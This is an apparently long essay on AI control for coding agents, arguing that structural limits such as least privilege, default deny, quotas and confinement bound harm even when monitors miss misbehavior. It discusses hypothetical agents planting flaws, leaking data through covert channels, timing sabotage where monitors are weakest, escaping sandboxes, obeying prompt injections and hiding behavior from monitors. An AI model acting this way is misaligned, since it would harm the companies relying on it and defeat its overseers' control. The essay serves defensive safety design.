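# Designing AI control that does not depend on detecting misbehavior

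## Fallible monitors and the hierarchy of controls

AI control is the practice of arranging an AI system's work so that outcomes stay acceptable even if the model tries to subvert its overseers. In a typical case, a company uses an AI agent to edit its software. An agent is a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions. This one reads the code, writes changes, runs the tests and submits the result. The company worries that the agent might deliberately insert a flaw or copy customer data outside the company, so it runs a monitor, which is a person or program that watches an AI system and flags or blocks what it judges to be misbehavior. Safety then depends largely on how often the monitor is wrong and on what other safeguards can prevent harm when it is.

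*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind first tries to train a model whose aims match its developers' intent. In case the training fails, the company adds measures around the model, such as access control and monitoring, to limit the harm a misaligned model can do. "AI control" usually refers to these added measures. They treat the model as what computer security calls an untrusted insider, like an employee who has access to a company's systems but may not be loyal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that "control" in engineering usually means managing a system's behavior toward a desired outcome despite disturbances and uncertainty. This broader sense would cover an autopilot correcting for wind. Unlike wind, a model working against its overseers might adapt to the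 controls placed on it.

### Why monitors miss things

A monitor can miss a harmful act or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. Many automated monitors produce a suspicion score, and the company chooses how high the score must be before someone is alerted. Lowering that threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

When harmful acts are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the agent makes 100,000 changes a year and ten of them are sabotage. The monitor catches 90% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of honest work. Staff then receive about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is genuine, and one act of sabotage still gets through. If staff can investigate only 100 alerts a year, the company has to raise the alert threshold until the false alarm rate drops to about 0.1%.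 This also lowers the detection rate, perhaps to 60%, in which case four acts of sabotage get through.

Because real sabotage is rare, the company also can't be sure how good its monitor is. Ten real cases are too few to measure a miss rate, and nobody knows about the ones the monitor missed. Testers therefore stage sabotage and count how often the monitor catches it, but staged sabotage may be easier to spot than real sabotage, or different in other ways. Running monitors on real incidents, as Anthropic has done, avoids this problem, but a company can only do it after something has gone wrong.

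Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer widens, especially at machine scale and speed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that even human experts struggle to oversee work such as finding vulnerabilities in a complex codebase. A flaw planted in code can also look just like an honest mistake. Developers could train the model against whatever the monitor flags, but Shah and colleagues point out that it may then learn to hide the bad behavior instead of dropping it.

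A monitor's average detection rate is misleading when an agent can choose its moment. A monitor that catches 90% of staged sabotage may catch nearly all the clumsy kinds but only half of the subtle ones. The average applies to accidents, but a capable agent could do honest work for months and then act once, where the monitor is weakest. Adding a second monitor helps less than multiplying their miss rates would imply. Two monitors that each miss 10% together miss 1% only if their misses are independent, and similar monitors tend to miss the same things. The "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which layers of defense have holes that occasionally line up, also assumes that failures are random. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the models that safety science has moved beyond.

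Monitoring is still worthwhile. Shah and colleagues call it particularly important because monitors improve as AI improves, and the developer can use each new model to monitor the next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that run on every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But improved monitors may still fall behind the agents they watch, and they don't help where they aren't running. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring did not cover all the runs in which models used tools.

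The same document separates monitoring from security measures, which limit what an AI system can access or affect. A structural limit holds whatever the model does, because it does not depend on judging the model's behavior. If the agent in the opening case has no route to the customer database, the database is protected from the agent even if the monitor misses an attempt to reach it.

### The five levels

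Industrial safety has a standard way of comparing such measures. It starts from the hazard, a source of possible harm. In a factory that might be a solvent or a blade; for an AI agent it might be an ability, a credential (a password or access key) or a network connection. In its *Hierarchy of Controls*, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) ranks the possible responses in five levels and tells employers to work from the top down.

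**Elimination** removes the hazard. A factory does this when it changes its process to stop using a toxic chemical that workers could breathe in. A software company does it when it deletes a master password that opens every customer account, so that neither the agent nor anyone who tricks the agent can misuse it.

**Substitution** replaces a hazard with something less dangerous that does the same job, as when a printer changes from solvent-based to plant-based inks. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports a similar change at OpenAI, whose most advanced models now train with a stored version of the web instead of the live one. The models can still look things up, but they can't reach outside computers through a stored page. NIOSH warns employers to compare the substitute's risks with the original's, and the same warning applies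 here because a stored page can still contain hostile text.

**Engineering controls** put a physical or technical barrier between the hazard and what it could harm. Factories use guards, enclosures and ventilation. The AI counterpart is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code or agent inside it can reach.

**Administrative controls** are rules, instructions, training and review steps, which work only if people or models follow them. NIOSH's examples include job rotation, rest breaks and adjusting the speed of a production line. For the coding agent, the standard example is a rule that an engineer must read each change before it goes live.

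**Protective equipment**, such as gloves, hard hats and respirators, comes last. It protects the person exposed to a hazard after all the other controls have failed to stop it. For AI, the nearest equivalents are backups and the hardening of systems that an agent might damage. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, so that an attacker with dangerous capabilities still could not do severe harm. They have human attackers in mind, but a patched system resists a rogue agent just as well. The analogy with gloves is loose, because a backup repairs damage afterwards instead of reducing it as it happens, and it does nothing about data that has already leaked.

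NIOSH ranks the controls in this order because the top three levels control exposure without much human action, while rules and protective equipment demand constant effort from workers and supervisors. Whether accident data support the ranking is a separate question. The reasoning needs one adjustment for AI. In a factory, a hazard such as a solvent is separate from the worker, and even a careless worker wants to avoid being poisoned. An AI agent is both the worker and a possible source of the harm, so an instruction to the agent relies on the cooperation of the thing the company is guarding against.

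That adjustment matters when people apply the ranking to AI. Ziosi and colleagues start from a shorter ranking in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, which puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. According to the guide, safety built into a product is likely to last, whereas guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues compare inherently safe design to filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the ability. They rank measures that shape the model's behavior next, such as training on human feedback, followed by measures applied to the surrounding system.

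The middle of this order looks wrong for AI control. A model trained to refuse a task may still be able to do it, so the training is a safeguard only if the model holds back, which AI control does not assume. Such training is closer to drilling workers in a safety rule than to redesigning the plant.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that an AI system is safe, treats such training more cautiously. It puts eliminating hazards first but accepts that complex AI development will not always allow this, leaving developers to reduce the risk instead. Its example is a training method with which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organization, reported cutting the risk of scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1%. The risk that remains after all the chosen measures are in place is called residual risk, and somebody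 has to decide whether to tolerate it, as nuclear regulators do with the small chance of a radiological spill. How reassuring a rate under 1% is depends on how many opportunities the agent has to scheme.

### What you don't have, can't leak

The most developed thinking about the top of the ranking comes from chemical engineering. In 1974 a chemical works at Flixborough in England blew up. According to NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, a bellows failed in temporary piping between two reactors, and 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapor escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. The toll would have been much higher on a weekday.

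Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, treat the poor engineering of the bypass as the principal cause. They add that the consequences would have been far less severe if the plant had held less flammable liquid, had not kept it above its normal boiling point, or had put the control room further away. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, explains why the plant held so much liquid. Each pass through such a plant converted only a little of the raw material, so most of it recirculated, and this unconverted material made up most of the liquid that fed the explosion.

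Inherently safer design means reducing hazards in the design itself before adding protective devices. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) credits Trevor Kletz, who worked for the British chemical company ICI, with first articulating the idea in 1978. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, Flixborough inspired his lecture that year, "What You Don't Have Can't Leak". Until then, the usual response to danger had been better procedures, more safety interlocks and better emergency plans. Kletz proposed changing the process so that the plant needed fewer of these safeguards. His original terms, such as "intensification" and "attenuation", were difficult, and Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* recounts how the Center for Chemical Process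 Safety, an industry body, recast them as four plain verbs in 2007.

To *minimize* is to keep less of the dangerous thing. After methyl isocyanate, a chemical intermediate, leaked at Bhopal, India, in 1984, many companies drastically cut their stocks of hazardous intermediates, which Kletz describes as convenient but not essential to store. Some plants now make phosgene, a very poisonous gas, on site as they use it. Computer systems can accumulate permissions in a similar way. OpenAI reports reducing "standing privileges", which are permissions an account holds all the time, whether or not its current task needs them. This follows the security principle of least privilege, under which each person, program or agent gets only the permissions its task needs.

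To *substitute* is to use a safer material or method. In one of Kletz's examples, a waterworks adjusts the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. It could add too much sulphuric acid, but excess carbon dioxide will not dissolve. Giving the coding agent made-up customer records to test against is somewhat similar, because no real customer's details escape however badly the agent handles the records.

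To *moderate* a hazard is to keep it in a milder form or under milder conditions. Chemical plants dilute or refrigerate chemicals, or load them as pellets because fine powder can explode. A database credential is moderated if it allows an account to read records but not alter them, or to fetch at most fifty records an hour.

To *simplify* is to remove complexity that can cause faults. A plant that stacks its vessels so that gravity feeds them needs fewer pumps, which leaves fewer pumps that can leak. OpenAI's removal of potentially vulnerable services shared by several workloads is an example, since each shared service is a possible path from one workload to another.

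Kletz also used fire protection to illustrate three kinds of safety measure that people tend to confuse. A water spray is active protection because someone or something has to turn it on, and the valves may stick. Fire insulation is passive because nobody has to turn it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Building with a material that does not burn is inherently safer because there is no fire to put out.

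The three map well onto the coding agent. A monitor corresponds to the water spray because it has to detect trouble and respond in time. This is true even of a fully automatic monitor that blocks actions, though it might pass for an engineering control because it is a piece of equipment. The sandbox corresponds to the insulation, and withholding customer data from the agent corresponds to using material that does not burn.

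A safety device can respond exactly at its setting and still be too late. At T2 Laboratories in Florida in 2007, a reactor normally ran at about 50 pounds per square inch, and its relief disc was set to open at 400. By the time a runaway reaction reached that pressure, according to Murphy and Ackroyd, it could no longer be controlled. The vessel burst within seconds and four people died.

Kletz called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas", and removing one hazard can increase another. Murphy and Ackroyd give the example of a solvent with a lower boiling point, which guards against runaway reactions but catches fire more readily. They also describe a 2008 explosion at an insecticide plant in West Virginia, close to a tank of the chemical that had leaked at Bhopal. The explosion killed two people and could have been much worse if a blast shield and water cannons had not protected the tank. Murphy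 and Ackroyd present this as a success for inherent safety. But by Kletz's distinction the shield was passive protection and the cannons were active, so the episode is better evidence that added barriers are worth having when a hazard cannot be removed.

Kroll and colleagues write that current AI research and development "under-attend" design-level safety in favor of better-behaved models, tests, filters and guardrails. Their case for designing hazards out does not rest on a belief in scheming models, since they are unsympathetic to worries about hypothetical future AI and reject the framing of risk "from AI". Timing probably explains part of the neglect. NIOSH observes that elimination and substitution may be the cheapest options at the design stage and the hardest to fit into an existing process. OpenAI rebuilt its research environments while models were already running in them, and reports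 "great cost and delays".

### Where sandboxes, permissions and review belong

A sandbox is an engineering control, so NIOSH's criteria for a good engineering control make a reasonable checklist for it. It should be part of the original design, block the hazard at its source, require little action from users, not interfere with their work, and prevent them from tampering with it. Tampering deserves the most attention because the sandbox is software and its "user" is an agent that may be good at finding software faults. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation even for programs that only process a model's outputs, since those outputs might compromise them. It has also designed its network barriers so that one breach alone does not give access to the internet.

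Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that sandboxes suit AI agents better than they suit people. A company can make a fresh copy of the agent for each task, give it only the files that task needs, and delete it afterwards, which it cannot do with an employee. Nobody then has to watch the agent closely. The argument is persuasive as long as the sandbox is secure and someone has correctly identified what each task needs.

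Permission limits are harder to place in the hierarchy because the same words can describe three different measures. For example, a rule may say that the coding agent cannot release software to the live servers. If no credential for remote release exists, perhaps because staff install every update by hand at the machine, the hazard is gone and the limit counts as elimination. If a release key exists but software prevents the agent from using it, the limit is an engineering control, and it is only as reliable as that software. If the agent can use the key but its instructions forbid it, the limit is an administrative control. NIOSH classes "limiting access to hazardous areas" as an administrative control, which fits limits that rely on people obeying them, such as a sign on a door. A company that says its agent "cannot" release software should be able to specify which of the three measures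 it means.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, build an enforced limit. They point out that an agent that only has to summarize an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. If the agent has those tools anyway, the company is relying on the model to refuse when the email contains a prompt injection, which is text from an outside source that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. Their system offers the agent a tool that can do damage only if the task requires it and the current state *s* includes all the facts the tool needs in order to run (*R* ⊆ *s*) and all the authorizations it needs (*α* ⊆ *s*), such as a recipient whom the user has confirmed.

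Ordinary guardrails check a call after the model has attempted it, whereas this system decides beforehand which calls are available to the model. The authors state two weak points. The protection fails if the platform accepts a call to a tool that is not on the menu, or if an untrusted step can grant an authorization, for example when the text of an incoming email can mark a recipient as confirmed.

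The design uses default deny, which means forbidding every action except those explicitly allowed. Allowing everything except a list of known dangers would bring back the monitor's problem in another form, since whoever writes the list has to foresee each harmful act. Forgetting an item under default deny is inconvenient, because the agent cannot do something useful until a person adds it, but forgetting an item on a list of dangers leaves a harmful action available to the agent.

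Designers also have to choose what happens when the safety system itself breaks. A system that fails closed stops or refuses when this happens. If the filter between a sandbox and the internet crashes, a design that fails closed blocks all traffic, while one that fails open lets all of it through. Failing closed interrupts work whenever something breaks, so people are always tempted to make exceptions. OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts similarly favors stopping when in doubt. Staff should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But the rule relies on people to carry it out, and it doesn't require a pause until the 30 minutes are up.

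That makes the rule an administrative control, like human review of the agent's code. Software can enforce part of the review, for instance by refusing any change that lacks an engineer's approval. This check is an engineering control, but it guarantees only that someone approved the change. Whether that person read the code, understood it and had time to think depends on training, workload and habit, as with any factory procedure.

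The company cannot design this step away, because some hazards are inseparable from the product. AIChE gives the example of gasoline. A refinery can hold less of it at a time and handle it in safer equipment, but it cannot make gasoline that does not burn. A coding agent likewise has to hand in code, and closing the authorized channel it uses to do so would mean losing the work. The sandbox contains the agent while it writes the code, but the company then takes the code out and runs it, along with any planted flaw the reviewer missed.

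## What theory says about limits that hold when detection fails

A short calculation shows how much depends on the monitor's miss rate, and what the company can still count on when nobody knows it.

### A bound that needs no detection rate

Let *R* be the set of actions an agent can reach. For each action *a* in *R*, let *h*(*a*) be the harm it would do and *m*(*a*) the chance that the monitor misses it. Suppose for now that the monitor blocks whatever it catches, so a caught action costs nothing. An agent bent on damage will choose the action for which the product of the two is largest, and the company's expected loss is then

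max over *a* in *R* of *m*(*a*) × *h*(*a*).

If nobody knows *m*, the company has to assume that the monitor may always miss the action the agent picks, so its only safe bound is the largest *h*(*a*) for any action in *R*. Better monitoring lowers *m*. Structural limits don't change *m*, but they remove actions from *R* or reduce the harm that the remaining actions can do.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the worst thing the coding agent can do with its access to the live servers would cost $10 million. In staged tests the monitor catches 99% of attempts, which gives an expected loss of $100,000 per attempt. But the agent chooses how and when to act, and if the monitor catches only half the attempts of the kind the agent chooses, the expected loss is $5 million. If the company removes the agent's access to the live servers, and the worst action left is wrecking a test environment that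 costs $20,000 to rebuild, the agent can't do more than $20,000 of damage in one action even if the monitor catches nothing.

To reduce the expected loss to $20,000 by monitoring alone, the company would need a monitor that catches 99.8% of attempts at the $10 million action, including those best suited to evade it. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.2%, testers would have to stage about 1,500 attempts and see the monitor catch every one, and the result would hold only for attempts like the staged ones.

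### Small harms add up

The $20,000 bound covers one action. An agent that does $20,000 of damage 500 times without anyone noticing has done $10 million of damage, which leaves the company as exposed as it was without the bound. A limit on single actions therefore also needs a quota on the number of actions. If the agent can carry out at most *k* actions before a person renews its quota, the loss between renewals can't exceed *k* times the largest *h*(*a*). With a quota of five, the maximum loss is $100,000.

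Monitors are more useful against repeated harmful acts than against a single disaster. If the company shuts the agent down the first time the monitor catches it, the expected number of harmful acts that get through before then is *m*/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the fraction of acts the monitor misses. That is one act for a monitor that misses half of them and nine for a monitor that misses 90%. Even the worse monitor limits the expected loss to $180,000. But the formula assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch each act as it was to catch the ones before. If it cannot detect this kind of damage, it will miss all 500 acts, and only the quota will stop the agent.

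*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) builds quotas into a formal permission system. Staff rate each resource from 0 to 1 by how much damage access to it could spread, and set a total budget for each session. Software outside the model deducts from the budget before every action, and the agent can access a resource only if its rating fits within the remaining budget. When the agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets narrower permissions and inherits the deductions so far. Muruaga proves that no agent in such a chain can reach more than the one above it. The proof is short because permissions and remaining budget can never grow along the chain.

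Muruaga acknowledges that harm spread over several sessions can escape the guarantee, because the system keeps separate records for each session. The proof also covers only a single chain of delegation. Sub-agents working in parallel stay within the total only if they all draw on the same account.

Adding up the harms of separate actions also misses harm that comes from combining them. Reading a confidential document and sending an email outside the company are each harmless alone, but together they can leak the document. Muruaga's system therefore also keeps a list of forbidden combinations. No permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list includes at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. Someone still has to write a complete list, and in Muruaga's tests, leaving out one pair let through about 40% of the data thefts that the full list had stopped.

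*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that least privilege is not enough for agents, because they can combine, approve and amplify permissions across a company's systems. It proposes instead to map which agents can influence which others, for instance because one writes to a file that another reads. Designers can then look for chains of influence that add up to an authority no single agent should have.

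### Harm that nobody can undo

So far, we have assumed that a caught action does no harm. In practice, many monitors raise the alarm after the agent has acted, and the value of the alarm then depends on whether anyone can repair the damage.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt a formula that banks use for loan losses to estimate the expected harm from an AI agent. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how much it can reach. The probability grows with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step carries a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

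Severity depends on how much of the harm people can undo. Nagaraj and Lee calculate this share as the chance of detecting the act in time multiplied by the chance of repairing the damage after detection. For a deleted file with a good backup, the chance of repair is close to 1, so detection is valuable. Once customer data has left the company, that chance is zero, and detecting the leak then undoes none of the harm, however accurate the detector is.

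Nagaraj and Lee also warn against estimating the three factors separately and multiplying the averages, because an attack tends to raise the probability of harm, suppress detection and widen the agent's reach together. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of the error matters more than its size.

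The paper's main theorem sets a lower bound on the average loss across the worst 1% of an agent's sessions when some harm is irreversible. If an irreversible event costs at least *θ* and happens in a share *p* of all sessions, with *p* below 1%, that average is at least *θ* × *p*/0.01. In the paper's example, *θ* is $50,000 and *p* is about 0.59%, which gives just under $30,000. No amount of review or rollback can bring the average down to the $2,500 the institution tolerates, so the institution has to make the irreversible action impossible, or nearly so.

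The theorem's strong conclusion depends on a strong assumption, that review cannot stop the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, and add that if review blocks the action with probability *q*, the bound is multiplied by 1 − *q*. On their numbers, review that blocked 92% of such actions would bring the $30,000 bound under the tolerance. Their simulated losses were larger, at about $148,000, and would require review to block more than 98%. A monitor could in principle do this if it blocks actions before they take effect, but not if it only sends alerts afterwards. The theorem is therefore best read as a reason to ask, for each irreversible action, whether anything can reliably intervene in time.

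The required rate becomes harder to reach as the number of sessions grows. In a separate simulation, Nagaraj and Lee let reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examined. Irreversible disasters still occurred in about 0.066% of sessions, or about 660 a year for a company running a million sessions annually.

### Structural and detective mechanisms

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the safeguards around a model into four kinds. Preventive mechanisms screen inputs and actions beforehand. Detective mechanisms, such as activity logs and anomaly detectors, watch during or after the action. Corrective mechanisms, such as rolling back a change or ending the session, start after a problem is detected. Structural mechanisms, including sandboxes, resource quotas, network isolation and least-privilege defaults, "enforce invariants regardless of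 model behavior".

When detection may fail, the important distinction is between structural and detective mechanisms. Corrective mechanisms are detective, because a rollback that waits for an alert does not happen if the detector misses the problem. Preventive mechanisms can be either structural, like lists of approved tools, which hold whatever the model does, or detective, like classifiers that look for prompt injections and can make errors.

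It is easy to overcount defenses when one depends on another. For an agent that fixes bugs, Ng and colleagues propose five layers: a sandbox without network access, a short list of pre-approved tools, a limit on which directories the agent can write to, a behavioral monitor, and automatic rollback when the monitor raises an alert. If the monitor misses an attack, the rollback never starts, so one error disables two of the five layers, even though their paper describes such layers as independent.

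Ng and colleagues also surveyed 52 publicly reported incidents involving AI systems between 2016 and January 2026. They judged that working safeguards around the model would have fully prevented 40 and partly mitigated 11. These figures support structural limits less than they appear to, because the researchers counted output filters and monitors as safeguards and judged in hindsight what would have worked.

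Schwab, a software engineer who applies the NIOSH ranking to software failures, finds a similar habit in post-incident reviews. Teams that look for a fix to make a failure less likely to recur, plus an alarm to catch it sooner, tend to leave the failure possible. They may never consider deleting the sensitive data instead of securing it.

### What the agent can really reach

The bound depends on knowing *R*, and an agent can often reach far more than anyone intended. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) derives an agent's reach from its credentials, file permissions, network routes and any services that will act on its behalf. An agent that cannot delete a backup directly may still be able to do so through another service. Even read-only access can leak data, because anything the agent can read may end up in its output.

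Saltzer and Schroeder described the difficulty in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, when users who didn't trust one another were beginning to share large computers. They ask whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. To answer that, someone has to check not only O'Hara's own permissions, but also whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on up the chain.

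Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of them apply directly to the bound.

**Least privilege** keeps *R* small. Saltzer and Schroeder value it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, but it also shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have misused a given permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adapts the principle to agents by tying permissions to the current task instead of a lasting identity, so they change when the task does. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) presents least privilege as an alternative to training models to refuse. A safe agent seldom needs to decline a job, but it should use only the authority granted for that job.

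**Fail-safe defaults** are what the previous section called default deny. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that they also make mistakes easier to notice. A fault that wrongly refuses access soon draws a complaint from someone with a legitimate need, while a fault that wrongly allows access may go unnoticed because normal work continues. The difference is even greater with a hostile agent, because only the agent knows about the fault and it has a reason not to report it.

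**Complete mediation** means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are tempted to relax the checks. They are also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Every unchecked route adds actions to *R* that the company left out of its calculation.

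**Economy of mechanism** means keeping the protective system small and simple. People doing ordinary work don't try improper access routes, so ordinary use won't reveal them. Finding them requires inspecting the system line by line, which is practical only if it is small. So a sandbox with many convenient features is harder to trust, even if each feature seems harmless.

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a problem for anyone relying on the bound, because a company can write a careful list of minimal permissions and still be wrong about *R* if its systems are too complicated to inspect or leave some routes unchecked.

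Saltzer and Schroeder also considered recording break-ins instead of preventing them. They compared this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know. Computer systems of the time rarely used this approach because a clever intruder could undo the damage and alter the records. Modern logs are harder to alter. Muruaga's system and the one that Ng and colleagues propose both link each entry to the previous one so that changing an old entry breaks the chain, but even an accurate log cannot undo an irreversible act.

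### The confinement problem

Even a short, well-checked list of permissions doesn't determine what information can get out. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Wrong results would be evidence that the program had done its job badly, but the customer would usually see no sign if it had passed the data to the program's owner. Saltzer and Schroeder define confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

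Lampson's rule of total isolation, that a confined program may not call any other program, would solve the problem. He dismisses it as impractical because a program on a shared machine depends on the machine's supervisor, roughly today's operating system. A more workable rule is that every program the confined one calls must be either trusted or confined too. The supervisor must then block every possible leak, and Lampson doubts that anyone can rigorously identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity.

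Some information has to flow out. If the program charges for its work, its owner must see a bill, and the bill can carry a message. Restricting the bill's form can cut this to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating the leak is much harder. Other information escapes through unintended side effects. Programs sharing a machine affect one another, and any effect that another program can observe might carry information. Suppressing these effects can take a lot of resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggests limiting how fast information can escape, which takes fewer.

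How well such a limit protects a secret depends on the secret's size. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under five minutes, while a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 250,000 years. A company that can't close every channel can still protect very large files by limiting the rate, but it has to keep small secrets such as keys out of the sandbox altogether. This follows Kletz's advice not to have the thing that can leak.

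Lampson also requires a confined program to have no memory between jobs, since otherwise it could collect data on one job and hand them over on another. Starting a fresh copy of an AI agent for each task satisfies this requirement, as long as the old copy leaves nothing behind for the next one to read. The authorized channel is harder to control, because a bill can follow a fixed form, but a coding agent may deliver thousands of lines of text that no form can restrict so tightly.

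### Where the chemical analogy fails

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) applies inherently safer design to machine learning. It recommends using models that people can interpret and leaving out input data that have no causal relation to the outcome. These measures address unintentional errors on unfamiliar cases. They would do little to restrain a model that understood its task and worked against its overseers.

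Nagaraj and Lee list problems with an AI system under attack that do not arise with a hazardous chemical such as cyclohexane. The attacker adapts to whatever control is in place, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones, and the system may behave differently when it recognizes a test. These problems are serious for monitoring, because a catch rate measured last year may be useless against this year's agent. They matter less for the bound, which is already calculated for the agent's worst available choice.

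Adaptation can still enlarge *R*, because a more capable agent may find a way out of a sandbox that its predecessor could not. A sandbox has no equivalent of a steel vessel's pressure rating, which remains valid as long as the steel is sound. In their final chapter, Nagaraj and Lee model an arms race between attacker and defender. Deleting a dangerous option protects against every future level of capability, whereas the defender has to restore detection each time the attacker improves. But their model also includes a rate at which growing capability opens up new options, so the company has to keep looking for dangerous ones even though each deletion is permanent.

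The other weakness in the analogy is that an AI system's dangerous ability is often the useful one. Stocks of chemical intermediates were merely convenient, but a company pays for a coding agent because it is good at understanding and changing software, and the same skill would help it plant a flaw that reviewers miss. Limiting the agent's surroundings also involves a tradeoff. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that tighter containment reduces both the damage an agent can cause and what it can do, and advises designers to look for the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still finish its task.

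The chemical principles therefore apply better to the model's surroundings than to its own skills, because data, network routes and credentials do not adapt. Deleting a credential removes a hazard, as emptying a tank does, provided the agent cannot get another service to issue a new one.

Harm is also harder to calculate for software than for a tank. An engineer can estimate the energy in a given quantity of vapor, but the harm from a bad script depends on who runs it and what other systems do with the result. The company's $20,000 figure is based on the assumption that damage to the test environment would stay there.

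### Safety as a property of the whole system

That assumption is open to an objection from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of technology, people and organizations. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, to AI. The first is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A system can cause an accident even when every component works as specified, and it can be safe with an unreliable component if that component's failures cannot lead to harm.

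Dobbe discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway. US investigators found that the car's automation could not identify a truck crossing its path, and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways the manufacturer had warned against. A better vision system would have fixed only the first problem. Dobbe suggests either making such foreseeable situations detectable or restricting the system to conditions in which its errors cannot become dangerous. The second option is a structural limit, though the system it limits includes the driver and the road as well as the car.

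The same reasoning shows how the bound can fail. Suppose the company removes the coding agent's access to the live servers, but its engineers, short of time, start routinely copying the agent's scripts and running them there themselves. The access list still shows that the agent has no access, but its work now reaches the live servers through the engineers. *R* therefore includes those servers, and the worst case is $10 million again, even though nobody has broken into anything.

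Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, restates the objection in response to the International AI Safety Report, arguing that designers can build safety into whole systems but never into AI models alone. The objection applies most strongly to developers who hope to make the model itself trustworthy. It gives some support to structural limits, because Leveson argues that designers should rule out hazards instead of relying on low probabilities, and the bound follows a similar logic. She defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under worst-case conditions.

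The objection does rule out treating a limit as finished once the software is in place. According to Dobbe, anyone who controls a process needs a goal, the ability to act, a way to observe what is happening and an accurate picture of the process. In the example, the staff who maintain the access list have a goal and can act, but they cannot see the engineers copying scripts, so their picture of what the agent can reach is wrong. Correcting it is partly a matter of management. Someone has to be responsible for the limit and find out when working habits change, and someone has to ask why the engineers were so short of time.

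Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept much of this. They agree that many disasters come from drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly, and they recommend Leveson's method of hazard analysis. But they also consider current AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure itself, so they want to minimize how much the rest of the system relies on it. In aircraft and other critical systems, engineers may have to show that a failure will happen less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish this, so engineers also need to understand in detail how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby believe is not feasible for AI. They would therefore surround the AI component with simpler guards, some of them built and verified by conventional methods, so that the case for trusting the whole system needs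 only weak assumptions about the AI.

Risk is the product of severity and frequency, so engineers who take severity as fixed must limit frequency. Structural limits for AI agents are designed for the case where frequency is as high as it can be, so they bound severity instead.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of other vehicles, which again requires machine learning, so part of the trust they wanted to remove comes back. Software agents are easier to guard because many useful limits need no perception. A program can count the records an agent has fetched, or compare a network address with a list, without working out what the agent is trying to do. But a guard that checks code changes for planted flaws has to work out what the code does, which makes it a monitor with its own miss rate. How far a company can reduce its trust in the agent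 therefore depends on how many of the company's requirements a simple program can check. Such a program can check most permissions, but not whether the delivered code is free of sabotage.

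## Evidence from workplaces, hospitals and software engineering

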